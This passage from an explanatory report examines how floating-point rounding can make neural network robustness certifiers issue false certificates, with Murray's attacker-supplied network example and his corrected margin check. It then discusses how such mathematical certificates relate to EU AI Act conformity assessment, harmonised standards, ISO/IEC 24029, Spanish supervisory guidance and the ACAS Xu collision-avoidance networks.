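The Dafny proof treats the network as a function on real numbers, but a deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after almost every operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) showed that this gap affects verifiers in general. The result of a calculation can depend on the order and precision of its operations, which vary between computers, and every verifier tested could be made to give wrong results about deployed networks. Exact arithmetic in the verifier does not help, because the proof then applies to a network computed without rounding instead of the deployed one.

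In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) looked for false certificates from the verified certifier. For the three ordinary networks, he found them only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. He also searched ordinary image files at the standard radii and found none. The rounding errors were tiny, and most images passed the check by a comfortable margin.

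The result was different when Murray assumed that an attacker had supplied the network. He added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. But near one million, the usual 32-bit format can only represent multiples of 0.0625, so adding a million and then subtracting it turns 0.03 into 0 and 0.04 into 0.0625. The network kept 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier still certified 9,549 images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. With similar changes to the other networks, he refuted 204 certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9% of the certificates issued for CIFAR-10), though the search could have missed others.

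A larger Lipschitz constant cannot solve this problem, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore adds a separate allowance for rounding. In simplified form, if rounding can change the margin by at most D anywhere within the radius, a prediction is safe when

computed margin > L·ε + 2D

where L here limits how fast the margin itself can change. One D covers the rounding error at the original input and the other covers the error at the altered input. The resulting certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and it still takes only milliseconds per input. The allowance cost little certified accuracy except on CIFAR-10, where measurements of the network at higher precision recovered most of the loss.

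These errors matter most to someone who certifies a network from an untrusted supplier. A developer who trained the network is unlikely to encounter them at ordinary radii, but cannot rule them out without a check like Murray's. Brau and colleagues raise a related concern about LipNeXt, a newer network. It uses reduced precision during training, so whether its Lipschitz constant is valid also depends on the arithmetic of the whole process. A proof assistant has checked Murray's theory, but his certifier is an unverified Python program, so a programming error like those in GloRo's code could still produce a false certificate.

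## Mathematical certificates and EU conformity assessment

Engineers and lawyers usually use "certification" to mean a finding that a product meets legal requirements, which is not what machine learning researchers mean by it. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, calls the procedure for reaching this finding conformity assessment. A high-risk AI system, such as one that ranks job applicants or acts as a safety component in a machine, must go through this procedure before its provider (the company that puts it on the market) can sell it.

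A robustness certificate covers one model and one input, whatever the model's purpose, while conformity assessment covers a whole product with a stated purpose. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, lists requirements for high-risk systems that include risk management, data quality, logging, documentation and human oversight, as well as accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A system could therefore have a proof for every test image and still fail because it keeps no logs, or pass without any proofs. A computer can check a proof, but someone has to judge whether a level of robustness is adequate for a particular use, such as a medical device. Under the Act, the provider makes that judgement for most stand-alone high-risk systems.

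ELSA cited the Act, then a draft, as one reason for its research. Whether providers will need certificates depends on what the law and its technical standards require.

### What Article 15 requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces the main provision. High-risk systems must

- achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle;
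- be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings;
- resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities.

Article 15 covers adversarial examples under its cybersecurity duty. Researchers call resistance to them robustness, but the article uses that word mainly for coping with errors and faults, such as a failing sensor. A certificate against small malicious changes to pixels is therefore mostly evidence of cybersecurity in the legal sense. A certificate for changes in brightness could be relevant to both the cybersecurity and robustness duties, because either an attacker or the weather can change the lighting.

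Article 15 does not require proofs or any particular kind of test. It requires measures "to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks that use adversarial examples, but only "where appropriate". A proof can rule out some attacks in advance, and a filter that flags suspicious inputs may detect others. The article doesn't rank these options. It also allows providers to achieve robustness through backup systems or fail-safe plans, so a vehicle that switches to radar when its camera fails might comply even if its vision model is fragile.

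Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the level of robustness for which the provider has tested and validated the system. Certified robust accuracy could serve as an Article 9 metric, but so could accuracy under a list of known attacks, so providers can meet the testing requirement without a mathematical proof of robustness.

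*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, describes how the Act turns some of its ethical principles into binding requirements for high-risk systems. "Technical robustness and safety" was one of the seven requirements in the voluntary guidelines of 2019. The binding version is still vague about what a provider must show, and Article 15 leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods whose development the Commission must encourage.

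The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, Article 55 requires adversarial testing and adequate cybersecurity, but not mathematical proof.

The duties in Article 15 do not apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed them in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, they will apply to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products covered by separate EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

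### Harmonised standards

Companies usually rely on technical standards to interpret phrases like "appropriate level". A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request. Once its reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, systems that follow it receive a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that they meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

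The presumption covers only what the standard covers, as the European Commission notes in a draft of its request for standards. If a standard has a clause on sensor noise but none on adversarial examples, a provider that follows it can rely on the presumption for noise but has to justify its defences against attackers in some other way. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that each harmonised standard will have an annex showing which legal requirements its clauses cover. Following a standard is voluntary, so a provider may present proofs instead, but then it has to show that they satisfy the law.

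In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the Act, including one on robustness. The standards were originally due by April 2025. A joint committee, JTC 21, is doing the work, with participants from more than 20 countries, according to the Council of the EU. A Luxembourg government factsheet from Portail Qualité lists 18 published standards and 35 in development.

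The robustness standard is still at an early stage. An earlier draft, prEN 18229-2, covered both accuracy and robustness, and the Serbian standards institute ISS recorded the end of its comment period on 6 January 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the German standards register, dates the start of a separate robustness project, Part 5 of the series, to 4 August 2026. DIN lists an accuracy project with the same start date, and neither entry includes a draft. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now gives Part 2 the title "Transparency". Apparently the committee has split the old draft and still has to finish the robustness part. It started the robustness project only 16 months before the first high-risk duties apply.

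The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is further along. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* shows that the draft went out for formal comment on 7 May 2026 and is planned for publication in January 2027. According to StandICT.eu, it covers adversarial examples and provides objective criteria for judging technical solutions. Because the Act treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity matter, this standard may have more influence than the robustness standard on whether certificates against small pixel changes have any legal value.

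### What ISO/IEC 24029 says about proofs

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC already have a series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029. Part 2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers formal methods, the mathematical techniques that verifiers use. ISO and IEC prepared it with JTC 21, but an international standard does not by itself create a presumption of conformity.

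According to ISO/IEC, statistics can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, but proving it requires some form of formal analysis. In the process they describe, the developer defines a mathematical model of the network, states the requirement in mathematical terms, and then runs a verifier.

Their example of a requirement is that changing any one pixel must not alter an image's label. A 32×32 colour image has 1,024 pixels, each with 256³ possible colours, so a single image has about 17 billion altered versions. A verifier can save a lot of testing even for this simple requirement.

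A local property covers one sample and the inputs close to it. A network might, for instance, have to recognise a car in every version of a photograph rotated by up to 5°. ISO/IEC point out that this guarantee does not cover other photographs. A global property covers all possible inputs, or all valid ones. Global properties are easiest to define when each input variable has a meaning, such as the distance to another aircraft. With images, it is hard to say which inputs are valid. There are about 10^7398 possible 32×32 colour images, and almost all look like random noise.

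Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) includes a method that measures how far a system's performance drops under a disturbance. The developer chooses a threshold in advance, justifies it in the documentation, and considers the system robust if the drop is smaller than the threshold. With a threshold of 5 percentage points, a system whose accuracy falls from 95% to 88% in fog fails, while one that falls from 60% to 58% passes, although it is less accurate in both conditions. The size of the drop is therefore useful only alongside an accuracy requirement.

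ISO/IEC acknowledge that statistical searches for failures are not sound, but say they can explore the input space more widely than formal methods. The draft also describes a way to estimate the smallest harmful change from samples of the network's local Lipschitz constant. ISO/IEC recommend it only for comparing models with each other. This restriction is sensible because underestimating the Lipschitz constant makes this estimate too large, as happened in the GloRo code.

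ISO/IEC also recommend that developers recheck robustness if they change the network's arithmetic for new hardware. Testing is useful, but a few tests could easily miss the rare rounding failures that Murray found only by searching for them.

### How a national supervisor interprets the duty

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to robustness while companies wait for the European standards. AESIA accepts statistical, formal or empirical evidence, or a combination of these, and considers both local and global robustness important for high-risk systems.

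One of its examples is a system that helps the police identify false crime reports. The provider replaces a random 5% of the words in each selected report and checks how the output changes. For a report of 100 words and a list of 10,000 replacements, there are more than 10^27 ways to change five words. If 1,000 random versions all keep the same label, the provider can be 99.9% confident that at most 0.7% of the possible versions change it. That would be good evidence about random errors, but someone who chooses the words deliberately might still find a version that changes the label.

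AESIA also proposes what it calls an incomplete formal method for this system. The provider builds a function from word frequencies that gives the right result for a control group of reports, then compares the function's predictions with those of the AI system. Agreement is a test result, because it does not establish how the system behaves on reports outside the comparison.

In its other example, the provider of a system that recommends employees for promotion decides that no suitable formal method is available and uses statistical and empirical tests. The provider may be right about the imagined system, but this isn't true of such systems in general, because verifiers can handle many small networks with few inputs.

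AESIA's section on "certification of model robustness" uses "certification" even more loosely. It recommends that providers consider two kinds of licence and an ethics organisation's seal, and gives adversarial training as an example technique. Neither a licence nor adversarial training provides a mathematical certificate, because a licence restricts how people may use a model, and adversarial training can make a model more robust without proving that it is.

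The English version of AESIA's guide may even mistranslate the central point. ISO/IEC write that *proving* robustness requires formal analysis, but the translation reads "to test it requires some form of formal analysis", probably because the Spanish verb *probar* can mean either "prove" or "test". A provider who reads only the English version could conclude that ordinary tests count as formal analysis, or that every test needs a formal method.

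### Collision avoidance as a worked case

The ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks are a good example of what a proof can contribute to a safety assessment. Article 15 of the AI Act applies to aircraft only indirectly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves aircraft designs under a separate 2018 regulation, and the AI Act requires the Commission to take Article 15 into account when it writes detailed rules under that regulation.

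Each network is small, with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. For 41 of the 45 networks, Katz and colleagues proved a property about the advice for a distant and much slower aircraft. This property resembles a global property in the ISO/IEC sense because it covers every combination of measurements within the stated ranges and does not depend on test samples.

Tests alone would provide much weaker evidence of rare failures. The developers had simulated 1.5 million encounters. Even if these had been a random sample of real encounters and none had gone wrong, they would only show, with 99.9% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 4.6 per million. Showing a rate below one per billion with the same confidence would take about 6.9 billion encounters without a failure. The difference matters because EASA expects catastrophic failures in large aircraft to be about as rare as one per billion flight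 hours.

But the proof covers only the network's output at one moment. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of recommendations, how the aircraft respond and how accurate the sensors are. ISO/IEC use the term reachability for properties of this kind, which concern whether a system can ever reach a forbidden state from a given starting situation. An assessor would need to know this too, and would have to check that the software on board computes the same function as the network in the proof.

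Proofs are much less useful for the runway classifier described earlier. A requirement for the five-input model can be stated in distances and speeds, but a camera image has no such simple description. Durand and colleagues could certify only 16% of test images for camera movements of 10 cm. An assessor could use these results to support claims about particular images, but not about every approach an aircraft might make.

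### Should the law require proofs?

The main argument for requiring proofs is that tests cannot rule out an attack that nobody has tried. ELSA makes this argument in its agenda, and Mangal and colleagues make it in their defence of certified robustness. The argument is stronger under self-assessment, because the provider chooses the attacks and the thresholds, and a weak attack makes the system look more robust. A proof at a stated radius does not depend on how hard the provider tried to break the system, and an outside expert can check the proof.

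ELSA recommends testing and ordinary safety engineering where guarantees would reduce performance too much, and ISO/IEC present formal methods as a complement to other methods. Neither source concludes that every high-risk system needs a proof.

AESIA makes a practical argument for other kinds of evidence, warning that formal methods tend to need more processing power, memory and energy. *Article 15*, by the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes completed robustness test reports in its list of ways to demonstrate compliance. This is a yes-or-no item, so a provider could tick it even if the results were bad. Tests can also cover conditions that may have no usable mathematical description, such as snow, unfamiliar accents or worn-out sensors.

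A general requirement for proofs could also conflict with the duty to be accurate. For example, a law requiring proofs at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would exclude the best adversarially trained network, even though that network is more accurate than the certified networks compared earlier and may well be more robust.

It makes more sense to require proofs only for components where verifiers can provide them and the property is relevant to safety. Article 15 can be read to allow this, because what is "appropriate" can depend on the system. Verifiers now need only minutes for ACAS Xu, so computing time is no longer a good reason to rely on simulation alone. For a camera that has to recognise pedestrians in the rain, a standard would first have to define which images the proof should cover.
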